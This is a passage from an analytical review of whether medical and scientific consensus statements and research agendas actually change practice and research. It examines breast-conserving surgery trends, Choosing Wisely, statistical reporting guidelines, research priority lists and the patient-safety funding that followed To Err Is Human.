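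Lazovich, White and colleagues (1997), in *Change in the use of breast-conserving surgery in western Washington*, used a cancer registry covering 13,541 women around Seattle. Between April 1985 and the conference, 44.8% of women with stage I cancer and 25.8% of women with stage II cancer had breast-conserving surgery. From the conference to the end of 1993, the figures were 54.9% and 35.2%. Differences in its use by county, type of hospital, age and education also shrank. Lazovich and colleagues conclude that the recommendations had an effect, particularly on groups that had been least likely to have the surgery.

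Those figures are averages over several years before and after the conference, so they mix any effect it had with growth that was already happening. Gaps between hospitals also tend to narrow late in the spread of any treatment, as slower hospitals catch up.

Du, Freeman and Syblik (2000), in *What drove changes in the use of breast conserving surgery*, dealt with the trend directly, using monthly data on 169,466 women in nine areas of the United States from 1983 to 1995. They split those years into a baseline and three later periods, which began with the trial, First Lady Nancy Reagan's choice of a mastectomy in 1987, and the NIH statement. They estimated a starting level and a slope for each period, as in an interrupted time series, but with three interruptions instead of one.

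| Start of period | Immediate change in use (percentage points) | Growth during the period |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | +5.54 | None detectable |
| Nancy Reagan's mastectomy | −3.55 | 0.24 to 0.28 points a month |
| NIH statement | +2.37 | 0.24 to 0.28 points a month |

Use had also grown by 0.24 to 0.28 points a month in the baseline years, and the three slopes did not differ significantly. The statement therefore coincided with a small jump in use, equal to eight to ten months of ordinary growth, but no detectable change in the growth rate.

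These estimates also allow a rough check on the Seattle study. Applying the national slopes and jumps, except the jump at the NIH statement, to the two periods that Lazovich and colleagues compared still gives a rise of about ten points in the average, close to what they observed. Seattle may not have followed the national pattern, but the rise there can be explained without any effect from the conference.

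The statement's influence can reasonably be defended. *Effect of Nancy Reagan's mastectomy on choice of surgery for breast cancer* (1998) describes a dip in use followed by a return to the earlier rate, so some of the growth in the late 1980s was probably a recovery. The underlying trend may therefore have been weaker than the slope suggests, and the Medicare figures are consistent with this. Du and colleagues themselves suggest that the statement may have helped sustain growth in the 1990s, though a single series can't show whether growth would have faded without it.

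Surgeons changed their practice a great deal in the longer run. Evidence-Based Oncology's *Framing the debate* puts the mastectomy rate for early breast cancer at 77% in 1988 and 38% in 2004, and attributes the fall to both the research and the NIH statement, citing a later national study by Lazovich and others. The rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points a month, no faster than breast-conserving surgery was growing before the conference in Du and colleagues' study. From 2005 to 2008 the American mastectomy rate rose slightly, while the rate in a group of European centres kept falling.

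Surgeons also adopted the recommendation unevenly. The panel had endorsed a package of conserving surgery, removal of lymph nodes and radiotherapy. *Relation between appropriateness of primary therapy for early-stage breast carcinoma...* (2000) covers 144,759 women and uses the panel's standard to define adequate treatment. By the end of 1995, the share who received adequate treatment had fallen from 88% in 1983–89 to 78%, and the share who had conserving surgery without radiotherapy, lymph node removal or both had risen from 10% in 1989 to 19%. Mastectomy is easier to deliver completely, so as more women had conserving surgery, which the panel favoured, a smaller share received all the care it considered necessary. Counting only the type of operation would miss this decline.

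Guadagnoli, Shapiro and Weeks (1998) were more positive than other researchers about the quality of care. In *The quality of care for treatment of early stage breast carcinoma*, they found that practice in two states mostly agreed with the national conferences and trials. But agreement at one point in time does not show whether clinicians followed the conferences and trials or the other way round.

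### Choosing Wisely

Choosing Wisely is a campaign in which professional societies, rather than a government agency, list tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. According to *Do choosing wisely recommendations about low-value care target income-generating treatments provided by members?*, the campaign began in the United States in April 2012 under the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) Foundation. It has since spread to more than 15 countries and produced over 1,000 recommendations.

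Alan Rosenberg and colleagues, some of them at the insurer Anthem, checked seven Choosing Wisely recommendations against insurance claims. The claims covered about 25 million members over two or three years ending in 2013 (*Choosing Wisely in the real world*, Today's Hospitalist, 2016). Imaging for headaches fell from 14.9% to 13.4%, and heart imaging in people without heart disease fell from 10.8% to 9.7% (*Have the Choosing Wisely campaign recommendations led to changes in practice?*, The Hospitalist). Use of the other five services stayed level or increased (Syrop, *Choosing Wisely campaign only modestly reduces unnecessary services*).

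Each of the two falls is about a tenth of the starting figure, which is not trivial across millions of patients. But every doctor had access to the lists, so there was no comparison group. The claims data also end less than two years after the campaign began.

One explanation for the weak result is that the lists repeated advice doctors already knew. The Incidental Economist's *I don’t want to be right about Choosing Wisely* says, "None of these recommendations were news," and challenges readers to find a doctor who doesn't know that overusing antibiotics for sinusitis is a problem.

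The campaign's design may also have limited its effect. Lown Institute's *What have we learned after ten years of “Choosing Wisely”?* summarises the physician Elizabeth Rourke's argument that the same features made the campaign popular and ineffective. Doctors faced no penalty for ignoring it, and each society chose its own targets and tended to pick less important tests. Societies have to keep their members happy, so they are unlikely to start with the procedures that provide their members' income.

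Hospitals and clinics reduced overuse more often when they added active programmes to the Choosing Wisely lists, such as alerts in electronic records, than when they relied on publication alone. ABIM Foundation's *Health Systems are using Choosing Wisely® Recommendations* describes a review of 131 articles published up to June 2019, in which active programmes reduced overuse in 65% of cases. Programmes aimed at doctors worked better than those aimed at patients, and combinations of measures worked better than single ones.

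The 65% is probably too high. Only 17% of the studies had a control group, and a hospital whose programme failed has less reason to write it up. Still, trials with proper comparisons point in the same direction. *No magic bullets* reviews 102 trials from 1970 to 1993 that assigned health professionals to different interventions at random or nearly so. Conferences and unsolicited mailings on their own produced little or no change. Outreach visits and local opinion leaders ranged from ineffective to highly effective, but most often had moderate effects.

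Even so, adding a programme doesn't guarantee a result. In *Interventions to reduce low-value imaging*, most efforts to cut unnecessary scans worked, including every combined programme with an educational part, but the few that used financial measures showed no effect. This counts a little against the conditional view, which implies that payers should have considerable influence.

### Statements about how research is done

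The nearest equivalent for scientists is a statement about methods. Following one means doing or reporting something differently, which is a smaller change than studying a different subject, and other people can check for that change in researchers' papers.

In 1999 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) published guidelines on statistics in psychology journals. Psychologists relied heavily on significance tests, which assess whether a result would be surprising if there were no real effect. The task force wanted them to also report the size of an effect and a confidence interval, a range that shows how precisely the study measured it. In 2001 the APA endorsed confidence intervals in its publication manual, which most psychology journals use.

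Cumming, Fidler and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical reform in psychology*, examined articles in ten leading journals. The share reporting confidence intervals rose from about 4% in 1998 to about 11% in 2005–2006, while about 97% still used significance tests.

Some journal editors had much more success. From the 1980s, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman pressed authors at the *American Journal of Public Health* to report confidence intervals instead of relying on p-values, the numbers that significance tests produce. Fidler, Thomason and colleagues (2004), in *Editors can lead researchers to confidence intervals, but can't make them think*, read 594 of the journal's articles from 1982 to 2000. The share relying only on p-values fell from 63% to 5%, and the share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. But very few authors referred to the intervals when they discussed their results.

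From January 2014, the guidelines at *Psychological Science* encouraged authors to report confidence intervals. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics and use of open research practices* (Giofrè, Cumming and colleagues, 2017) found that the share of the journal's articles reporting them rose from 28% in 2013 to 70% in 2015. The share changed much less at the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, which had no such policy. The two journals publish similar research by similar people, so the guidelines are the most likely explanation for the gap. By then, the APA's advice had been available to authors at both journals for well over a decade.

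In 2016 the American Statistical Association published six principles on p-values, one of which was that scientists should not base conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, usually 0.05. Scientists read and cited the statement very widely, but there is less evidence that they changed their behaviour. Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022) searched more than half a million reports of randomised trials from 1990 to 2020 for phrases such as "marginally significant", which authors use when a result just misses the threshold. About 9% of the reports contained one, and the overall share stayed stable over the three decades. The researchers were not evaluating the statement, and many trials published by 2020 had begun before it came out. But authors who had stopped judging results by whether they passed 0.05 would have had less use for such phrases.

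The statisticians also disagreed about what should follow. In 2019 three of them, including the association's executive director, wrote an editorial urging scientists to stop using the term "statistically significant". The association's president then appointed a task force, which said in 2021 that p-values and significance tests make conclusions more rigorous when used properly, and researchers who wanted to keep using them could cite that statement.

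The strongest test of a research guideline involved animal experiments. The ARRIVE guidelines, which a British body for laboratory animal research published in 2010, list what a paper on an animal study should report, including how the researchers housed the animals and allocated them to groups. Many journals endorsed the list. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) randomly assigned nearly 1,700 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* either to normal handling or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist.

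No paper in either the checklist group or the control group reported every item on the checklist. Only one of the 38 items improved. Details of how the animals were kept appeared in 74% of checklist papers and 52% of control papers. Authors could complete the checklist without adding the missing information to their manuscripts. Similarly, software developers in another experiment made much the same decisions whether or not they had read their profession's code of ethics.

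*Nature* and its sister journals had more success with a shorter list. In May 2013 they began requiring authors to report on basic methods, and editors followed up on the answers. Researchers compared animal studies published before and after the change, looking for four safeguards against bias, including random allocation and blinding. The share of papers that covered all four rose from zero to about 16%, while in matching papers from other publishers it stayed below 1%.

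### What the successful cases had in common

In nearly every clear success, someone other than the panel pressed its advice on particular people. Norway's Health Directorate did this for ultrasound, editors for statistics, and influential doctors for caesareans. *Using theories and frameworks to understand how to reduce low-value healthcare* draws a compatible conclusion from 48 studies, that knowledge is necessary but publishing guidelines or lists alone does not appear to change care.

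This mostly supports the conditional view, but the Ontario opinion leaders complicate it. They had no money to give out and no power to punish anybody, but their colleagues trusted them, and they did far better than audit and feedback, which looks more like enforcement. The conditional view, as usually put, emphasises money and authority and probably underrates persuasion by a trusted local colleague. Lomas, in *Retailing Research*, likewise doubted that presenting research more efficiently would be enough to change behaviour.

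Formal authority also achieved little when nobody checked what the papers reported. *PLOS ONE* could reject papers, but the trial's request for a checklist barely affected what authors wrote. An editor who looks for four specific items and writes back when they are missing is more likely to change reporting than one who collects a 38-item checklist.

Effort matters too, and the changes that required the least of it spread furthest. An author can add a confidence interval or a sentence about cages in a few minutes, even after finishing the study, but can't go back and randomise the animals. The changes that took little effort were also the easiest to make without thinking, as Rothman's authors showed. Moving a laboratory to a new research question takes far more work, so the results for confidence intervals probably overstate what publishing a research agenda could achieve on its own.

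### Does slow or partial change count?

Defenders of consensus statements think critics expect too much of them. Daniel Wolfson of the ABIM Foundation was not surprised by the insurance claims data, and told Medical Economics (*Choosing Wisely showing mixed results*) that the campaign "was really about changing attitudes" and encouraging conversations between doctors and patients. He accepted that education alone does not necessarily change behaviour. On this view, the lists prepare clinicians for the alerts and feedback that come later, and a hospital can cut unnecessary scans more easily if the radiologists' own society has already called them unnecessary.

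That is plausible, and the active programmes built on Choosing Wisely lists are some evidence for it, but it changes the claim. If the purpose was to change attitudes, someone should measure them before and after, and in Ontario attitudes were already right beforehand.

A stronger argument is that practice does change over time. Sox points out that doctors no longer freeze patients' stomachs to treat ulcers or perform the most disfiguring mastectomies, although it is difficult to attribute such changes to any particular study or panel. A small shift can also affect many people. In the nine areas that Du and colleagues studied, surgeons treated about 13,000 women with early breast cancer a year, so an increase of 2.37 percentage points means that about 300 more women a year kept their breast. If the conference caused that increase, it would be an excellent result for a meeting that lasted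 a few days.

Waiting longer, however, makes the cause harder to identify. Two years after a conference, an evaluator can still list the other things that might have changed practice. After 15 years there have been new trials, new drugs and a new generation of surgeons, and almost any panel that gave sensible advice will seem to have been followed. Rosen was right that two or three years may be too short, but anyone who argues this should also say how long would be enough and what result by then would count as failure.

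## Whether studies moved to the questions a statement named

Evaluators have mostly tested whether research agendas lead scientists to new questions by counting either the papers that cite an agenda or the papers that address its questions. Both counts are easy to misread. Most of the agendas they studied came from workshops, patient partnerships, a health ministry or a UN body, and few came from a professional society acting alone.

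### What a citation records

A researcher may cite an agenda because it gave them the idea for a study, to justify a study they had already planned, or out of politeness to its authors. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), a survey of about 200 people, 26% said they would cite others to stay on good terms with colleagues in their field, and 32% said they would cite a journal's papers to please its editors. Research agendas usually have senior authors, some of whom edit journals or review grants, so agendas probably attract more of these polite citations than most papers do.

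Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked researchers how much references in their 2015 papers had influenced their research choices. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2. They had discovered about 42% of the references after the early stage of the project, while analysing data, writing up or dealing with reviewers. A reference found that late can't have suggested the research question, though it can help to justify it.

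Highly cited works were somewhat more likely to have a major influence, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that the chance was 6% for a reference with a single citation, about 16% for one with 1,000 citations, and still only 21% for one with 10,000.

Reading the sentence around a citation is of limited help in judging whether the cited work influenced the paper. In *MUSES*, Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) asked researchers which earlier works had shaped or inspired their papers, then used a language model to classify how the papers described those works. The model found signs that a paper built on the earlier work's ideas, framing or methods for only 7.6% of the works the researchers named, though it may have missed some. Some researchers also named works that their papers didn't cite at all, so citation counts can miss influence as well as exaggerate it.

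### One hundred questions about biodiversity

In 2008 a group of conservation scientists and practitioners, mostly from Western Europe and North America, met to choose the questions whose answers would do most for conservation worldwide. After discussion and several votes they chose 100, which Sutherland and colleagues published in 2009. The participants came from universities and conservation organisations and did not speak for any one society, but they produced a clear research agenda.

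Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, found that 229 papers had cited the list by July 2016, and they sorted most of these by purpose. The largest group, 104 papers, cited it to support a general statement that conserving biodiversity is important. Another 70 used it to justify research on one of its questions or themes, 32 compiled priority lists of their own, and five pointed out topics that the list should have included.

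The 70 papers are the best evidence of influence, but researchers often look for justification after they have chosen a project. If the list were a typical reference with a few hundred citations, then by the estimates of Teplitskiy and colleagues it would have had a major influence on between 14 and 36 of the 229 papers. This is only a rough guide, because a list of research questions is not a typical reference. Even if the list inspired all 70 papers, that is less than one paper per question in seven years.

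Jucker and colleagues also scored each question on its relevance and on how much effort researchers had put into it. To measure relevance, they surveyed 222 conservation scientists and practitioners. Each respondent rated ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 10 according to how much an answer would help conservation worldwide, so each question received about 22 ratings. The team gave more weight to ratings from respondents who knew the topic well.

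To measure research effort on each question, the researchers searched Scopus by keyword for review articles published since 2009. They then read the titles and abstracts to see which articles were about the question, checking a random 100 when a search returned more than that. They counted reviews because a review suggests that a topic has matured enough to be summarised. In a preliminary check, the number of reviews also had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of original studies.

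Across the 100 questions, the correlation between relevance and effort was only 0.29, so relevance accounted for about 8% of the variation in effort. Jucker and colleagues classed 21 questions as neglected because they scored above average for relevance but below average for effort. Many concerned fresh water, how social structures affect people's relations with nature, or whether conservation measures work. Respondents rated the freshwater questions among the most relevant, yet over the previous five years researchers had published 72% more papers on conserving marine biodiversity than freshwater biodiversity.

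The figure of 21 is less striking than it looks, because splitting the 100 questions at the midpoint of each score would put about 25 in the neglected group even if relevance and effort were unrelated.

None of these results show whether the list redirected research, because the main analysis counted reviews published since 2009 and had no earlier baseline. Research on fresh water may have doubled after the list came out or stayed the same. Four of the ten questions with the most reviews were about climate change, a subject that was likely to grow even without a workshop.

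Even a much stronger correlation couldn't show whether the list redirected research, because it compares questions on the list only with one another. A perfect correlation could arise just because conservation scientists already agreed on what was important and were working on it. The list could also have doubled research on all 100 questions without producing any correlation.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. The survey came years after the list, and respondents gave higher relevance scores to topics they knew better. As Jucker and colleagues acknowledge, people may have rated a question highly because they had read so much research on it.

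Researchers could use the workshop's votes to test the list's effect properly, since some questions must have narrowly missed the final hundred. If the list mattered, research on the questions that narrowly made it should have grown more than research on those that narrowly missed.

### How much of a list researchers cover

Several evaluators have asked the simpler question of what proportion of a field's studies match an agreed list. The answer depends heavily on the dates of the studies and how broad the list is.

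In 2021 a consensus exercise in South Africa's Western Cape set 26 research priorities for emergency care. Holliman and Saunders (2025), in *Mapping the gap*, examined 246 papers from the province and found that 24% addressed at least one priority. Five of the 26 had no papers, including two on the wellbeing of emergency staff.

The papers date from 2017 to 2021 and were written too early to be a response to the list, so the 24% that Holliman and Saunders found is a baseline, not evidence that researchers ignored it. They wanted to confirm that the priorities were real gaps. Their figure is more useful than most of its kind because somebody can repeat the count for later years and see whether the share has risen. The five questions with no papers would be a particularly good test of the leading view.

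Holliman and Saunders also cite an earlier finding that only 7% of emergency care papers from two of the province's main institutions matched a national list drawn up in 2015. They suspect that one-off lists have little lasting influence unless researchers and clinicians keep talking afterwards. They may be right, but without a comparable figure from before the list, we can't tell whether the share rose or fell. The 7% may also be low because the list was narrow.

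Coverage can look much better when the list of priorities is broad. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, brings patients, carers and health professionals together to rank research questions, and one of its partnerships produced 23 priorities on childhood cancer. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) compared these priorities with 452 research grants, worth nearly £113 million in total, from 30 funders and found that every grant matched at least one priority.

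However, 365 of the 452 matched the first priority, which asks whether researchers can find effective and kinder treatments for children with cancer. Almost any laboratory developing a drug for childhood cancer could claim to be working on this. Nearly all grants from the years before the list would presumably have matched too, and a share that starts close to 100% has little room to rise. Any effect of the list would have to appear in how funders divided their money among the priorities.

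People can also easily recognise their existing work in broad priorities. When representatives of 16 funders met after the exercise, what they thought they were funding largely matched what they believed they should fund.

The narrower priorities are more informative. Five received no grants, including one on improving the experience of being in hospital, for example through better food and open visiting. The children who took part had ranked that one first. Another was how to make life easier for children with a Hickman line, a tube that stays in a vein for months so that staff can give treatment and take blood. This is discouraging, but the count began in January 2020, the year the partnership launched its survey to collect topics, so funders made some of the grants before the list was finished.

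### Growth after an agenda

Comparing the number of studies before and after an agenda is an improvement, provided the evaluator also checks how the rest of the field changed. In November 2009, 60 experts met at the sixth Pacific Vascular Symposium to plan how to halve the incidence of venous ulcers within ten years. Poor circulation in the leg veins can cause these sores. The experts' agenda appeared in December 2010. Members of a 2022 research retreat held by the American Venous Forum, a surgical society, later agreed on four questions from the agenda that a literature search could follow up.

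*A mapping review of Pacific Vascular Symposium 6 initiatives* (Moreno, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found 186 articles on the four questions from about 2000 to 2022. Its totals and ratios imply the following counts.

| Question | Articles before the agenda | Articles after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better scale for measuring chronic venous disease | 1 | 17 | 17-fold |
| Removing clots from deep veins | 9 | 101 | 11-fold |
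| Biological markers that predict worsening disease | 8 | 29 | 3.6-fold |
| An artificial valve for veins | 6 | 15 | 2.5-fold |
| All four | 24 | 162 | 6.8-fold |

All four questions attracted later studies, though very unevenly. The 17-fold increase is less impressive because it started from a single article. Despite the extra articles, nobody developed the new scale that the experts wanted for the lasting damage a clot can leave in a vein.

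Moreno and colleagues did not compare these increases with the growth of venous research overall. They offer a commercial explanation for some of the unevenness. American regulators approved new stents for veins after 2010, and companies had reason to pay for studies of clot removal, while nobody would obviously profit from a better rating scale. They conclude that money, time and expertise may matter more than clinical need in determining which studies get done.

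They also mapped the citations linking the articles to one another and to the symposium's own papers. Articles on rating scales had relatively few such links, even though research on that question grew fastest in proportion. Citations are weak evidence either way, but this pattern does not suggest that researchers were working through the symposium's agenda.

An Iranian study shows why the growth of the whole field matters. In 2008 Iran's health ministry and 40 medical universities drew up national research priorities for 2009 to 2013. *Iran’s research prioritization* (Fakhri, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) compared registered clinical trials that began in those five years with those from the previous five. It checked the trials against ten priorities for communicable diseases and ten for non-communicable ones.

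| Field | Trials on priorities, 2004–2008 | Trials on priorities, 2009–2013 | Share of the field's trials, 2004–2008 | Share, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicable diseases | 40 | 137 | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| Non-communicable diseases | 211 | 1,322 | 32.6% | 32.8% |

The share of trials on the ministry's non-communicable priorities barely changed. The number of these trials grew more than sixfold, counted in the same way as the venous articles, but trials on everything else grew just as fast. The share for communicable diseases fell.

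This is better evidence against redirection than a simple coverage count, but it has two weaknesses. The trial registry opened only in 2008, so most of the earlier trials are ones that researchers chose to register late, and they may not be typical. The ministry published the list in 2010, which left little time to plan, fund and start a new trial by 2013.

Individual topics also moved in different directions. Trials on hospital infections rose from 9% to 23% of the communicable disease trials, while those on leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies, fell from 19% to 3%. The earlier period had only 64 communicable disease trials, so neither change is strong evidence for or against the list's influence.

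Iranian researchers changed topic quickly, registering 739 trials with COVID-19 in the title between February 2020 and August 2023. Fakhri and colleagues attribute this partly to policymakers explaining more clearly what research they needed, but the pandemic alone seems enough to explain the change.

### What researchers say they did

Unlike counting papers, interviews let an evaluator ask researchers what they had already planned to study. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who had led or joined the alliance's partnerships or worked with the resulting lists of priorities, usually a Top 10. Researchers tended to use a Top 10 to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. Staley and colleagues heard of nobody who had changed their plans to take up a priority or dropped an interest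 because it was missing from a list.

This is close to what the following view predicts, though only three of the interviewees were researchers from outside the partnerships who had worked with a list. However, some researchers said that seeing their topic on a list gave them the confidence to keep applying for a grant. If they would otherwise have given up, the list changed what the field studied by helping existing plans survive, without changing anybody's mind about what was interesting. This effect would be very hard to detect by counting citations.

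People who write research agendas often don't know what research followed. Postma, Luchtenberg and colleagues (2024), in *‘It's Powerful’ The impact of involving children and young people in developing*, interviewed 15 researchers and three young people who had worked on agendas for research into children's health. None of the research teams had searched the literature for studies on their priorities since publishing them. Most had heard by word of mouth that somebody was working on the priorities, and a few had noticed citations, but the young people had heard nothing.

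Participants whose agendas listed broad themes found it especially hard to say whether anyone had addressed those themes. Postma and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which only 14% of such agendas included a plan for what to do after publication. Several researchers thought the work had succeeded if the young people enjoyed taking part and felt that adults had listened to them. That is a good aim, but it helps explain why so few teams checked whether anyone took up their questions.

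### When the authors carry out their own agenda

The most positive report comes from a research network, Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland, which published a list of priorities in 2015. In *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues (2026) write that studies across many hospitals have since addressed most of them. Some of those studies helped to change national guidelines. Sloane and colleagues do not give a count, and they were describing the network's own record while introducing its next list.

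The network drew up the 2015 list by surveying its own members and then based its research programme on the results. Sloane and colleagues acknowledge that those members may have had research agendas of their own. The list may therefore have recorded what they already intended to do. But a hospital that sees only a few children with a serious condition can't run a large trial by itself, and a shared list may have helped many hospitals agree on the same trial. That would be a real effect, and it would fit the conditional view because the people who wrote the list could also organise the work.

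The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, has done something similar on a much larger scale. In *Exploring the impact of the IPCC Assessment Reports on science*, Vasileiadou, Heimeriks and Petersen (2011) analysed citations to the IPCC's first four assessment reports. The reports' impact on scientific papers increased with each new assessment, independently of the growth of climate research. However, the citation pattern suggested that the references were quite generic, like those in the 104 papers that cited the biodiversity list to say that biodiversity matters.

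Petersen (2022), in *Disciplines*, makes a stronger case, drawing on historical and sociological studies of the panel. Scientists who write its reports point out gaps in the published literature and then do the missing research themselves, in time for a later report. Researchers who study ways of cutting emissions plan their collaborations and publications around the reports. The number of papers using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate, rises sharply before each round of reports.

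The modellers knew a report was coming and wanted their results in it, so the report may have caused the increase that preceded it. An evaluator using the tests described earlier would see that the growth started before each report, and might conclude that the panel was merely following the field. The studies don't establish how many of these papers researchers would have written anyway, since governments and the public were also becoming more interested in climate change.

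Few professional societies could reproduce these conditions. The panel reports repeatedly, so a scientist who fills a gap can expect the next report's authors to notice. Governments also ask it for particular reports, and in 2015 they requested one on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A society that publishes a single agenda gives researchers much less reason to plan their work around it.

The panel's influence also lends some support to the fear that consensus narrows a field. According to Petersen, modellers built their work around the targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, which limited the questions they asked. Growing crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide featured prominently in their results, but the models took little account of what this would mean for food security or human rights. Petersen cites the geographer Mike Hulme's argument that some important questions went unstudied as a result.

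## To Err Is Human and the growth of patient safety research

People who think that statements lead research often cite the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999), a report on medical error, although it was an academy report rather than a society's statement. Its committee estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. The estimate rested on older research, including a 1991 study that had attracted far less attention. The committee compared the deaths to a jumbo jet crashing every day, and the press covered the story heavily.

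The committee asked Congress to create a Center for Patient Safety within the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a small federal agency that pays for research on how doctors and hospitals deliver care. The centre would set national goals, draw up a research agenda and evaluate ways of preventing errors. The committee suggested a budget of $30 million to $35 million a year, growing to at least $100 million. NIH's staff, by contrast, had stopped consensus panels from addressing recommendations to any particular agency.

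### Counting papers and grants

In 2006, researchers published an evaluation of patient safety research after *To Err Is Human*. They searched MEDLINE, a large index of medical journals, for English-language articles on patient safety, and a federal database for research awards. Because such searches return many irrelevant results, four reviewers read the titles and abstracts and kept only the items that were mainly about patient safety or medical error. The reviewers did not know the study's hypotheses and read the items in random order. A fifth reviewer reclassified a tenth of the sample and agreed with them on 86% of the publications and 90% of the awards.

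This left 5,514 articles from the five years on either side of November 1999 and 567 awards from fiscal years 1995 to 2004. The evaluators divided these counts by the total numbers of MEDLINE publications and federally funded biomedical awards, so the general growth of medical research can't explain their results.

After *To Err Is Human* was published, articles on patient safety rose from an average of 59 to 164 per 100,000 MEDLINE publications. Reports of original research on the subject rose from 24 to 41 per 100,000 publications, and patient safety awards rose from 5 to 141 per 100,000 federal biomedical research awards.

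Original research accounted for only 17 of the 105 additional publications per 100,000. The other 88 were editorials, letters, reviews, guidelines, news items and the like. Original research fell from about 41% of patient safety publications before the report to 25% afterwards.

The subject matter also changed. Malpractice had been the most common subject, but its share of the articles fell from 6% to 2%, while the share on organisational culture rose from 1% to 5%. The committee had argued that badly designed systems cause more injuries than bad doctors do, so research shifted in the direction it wanted. The shift is better evidence of influence than the number of articles alone, because publicity about deadly errors could just as easily have produced more articles about malpractice.

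### Allowing for the earlier trend

Patient safety was already a growing subject before the report, so the evaluators used an interrupted time series to account for the existing trend. In the five years before the report, the shares of publications and of original research on patient safety each grew by about 3% a quarter. If that growth had continued, the average share in the next five years would have been about 1.8 times as high (1.03^20), because each quarter came 20 quarters after its counterpart in the first period. Awards had been growing by 62% a year, which would have multiplied them by about 11 over five years (1.62^5).

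| | Before (per 100,000) | After (per 100,000) | Observed multiple | Multiple if the earlier growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All publications | 59 | 164 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Original research | 24 | 41 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Federal awards | 5 | 141 | 28 | 11 |

Publications as a whole rose clearly above their trend, with an immediate jump that the evaluators estimated at 64%. That jump, followed by growth at the old rate, would have produced almost 3 times as many publications, slightly more than the 2.8 times observed, so publications grew no faster after the jump than before it. This pattern would be expected if the report mainly prompted discussion.

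On average, original research did no better than expected from its earlier trend. The evaluators found that its share fell by 21% when the report came out and then grew by about 5% a quarter instead of 3%, though the evidence for the faster growth was borderline (p = 0.05). At those rates, its share would have returned to the earlier trend after about three years and been about 16% above it after five.

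A famous report on medical errors seems unlikely to have made scientists publish fewer studies of them. The drop may come from the model, which allowed only one break in the trend, at the report's release. If research continued on its old path for two or three years and then sped up as new grants produced results, a model with a single break in 1999 would show an immediate fall followed by a steeper climb. The evaluators acknowledged that they had not allowed for the longer time that original research takes.

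Awards rose the most, but their earlier trend is also the least reliable. Judging from the evaluation's totals, federal agencies made only about 17 patient safety awards in the five years before the report. With growth of 62% a year, the yearly counts would be roughly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. If one of the seven awards in the last year had instead come in the first, the fitted growth rate would drop from about 57% to about 36% a year, and growth over five years would drop from about ninefold to less than fivefold. Growth of 62% a year also couldn't have lasted, because patient safety would have taken up every federal biomedical award by about 2018.

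The elevenfold projection is therefore little more than a guess, as is any estimate of the report's effect that depends on it. The timing of the increase is more informative. After allowing for the trend, the evaluators found no significant change in awards until fiscal year 2001, when the rate rose by 569%, to nearly seven times what the trend predicted. A few misplaced awards could not produce a rise that large in one year.

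Awards seem to have mostly stopped growing after that. If they had jumped sevenfold in 2001 and then stayed level, they would have averaged about 150 per 100,000 over the five years, close to the 141 observed. If they had also kept growing by 62% a year, the average would have been about 350. This pattern suggests that somebody had set aside a new sum of money.

### How the agency spent the money

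In December 2000, Congress passed a budget for fiscal year 2001 that, according to AHRQ, directed the agency to spend $50 million on research to improve patient safety. The agency's total budget rose by about $70 million, so it did not have to take the $50 million from its other research.

In December 1999, less than three weeks after *To Err Is Human* came out, AHRQ (1999) offered up to $2 million for four to six projects on reducing errors. Its director, John Eisenberg, called this "a small down payment". In *Rationale for the Fiscal Year 2001 HCQO Request*, the agency requested $20 million for patient safety in 2001, and Congress gave it $50 million.

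In September 2000 AHRQ and other federal agencies held a one-day meeting in Washington to ask doctors, patients, insurers and others which questions most needed research. The answers and the committee's recommendations went into six calls for proposals. By October 2001 AHRQ had announced 94 projects, more than five times the number of patient safety awards in the five years before the report.

| Type of project | Projects | Millions of dollars |
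|---|---|---|
| Collecting and reporting data on errors | 24 | 24.7 |
| Computers and information technology | 22 | 5.3 |
| Working conditions, such as fatigue and staffing | 8 | 3.0 |
| New approaches, such as training in teamwork | 23 | 8.0 |
| Educating clinicians about research results | 7 | 2.4 |
| Other | 10 | 6.4 |

Error reporting received about half the money because Congress required it, according to *A Strategic Approach for Funding Research* (2005), an account of the programme. The committee had also wanted better reporting systems. Some grants went to professional societies. The American College of Surgeons, for instance, received $1.6 million to study how societies can identify risks in their members' work and get members to respond.

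AHRQ had more trouble finding people to do the research. The committee had asked for centres of excellence, and AHRQ expected to fund up to five. It later told the Senate that it had funded only three because the field was "insufficiently developed". It used some of the remaining money to help less experienced groups become centres, and 19 of these groups received three-year grants. It also paid for training and supported established scientists who wanted to move into the field. A statement that only persuaded researchers that the topic was important would not have provided this money.

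The appropriation grew to $55 million in 2002 and $60 million in 2003, but then Congress changed its priorities. In *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, published in 2005, Lucian Leape, whose research had helped to reveal the scale of medical error, and Donald Berwick complained that almost all the money had been earmarked for information technology since 2004. They credited the original funding with drawing hundreds of new investigators into the field, and argued that the change was "quickly starving the new recruits" who wanted to study anything else. The research AHRQ could pay for changed between 2001 and 2004, although the committee's recommendations did not.

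### What lasted

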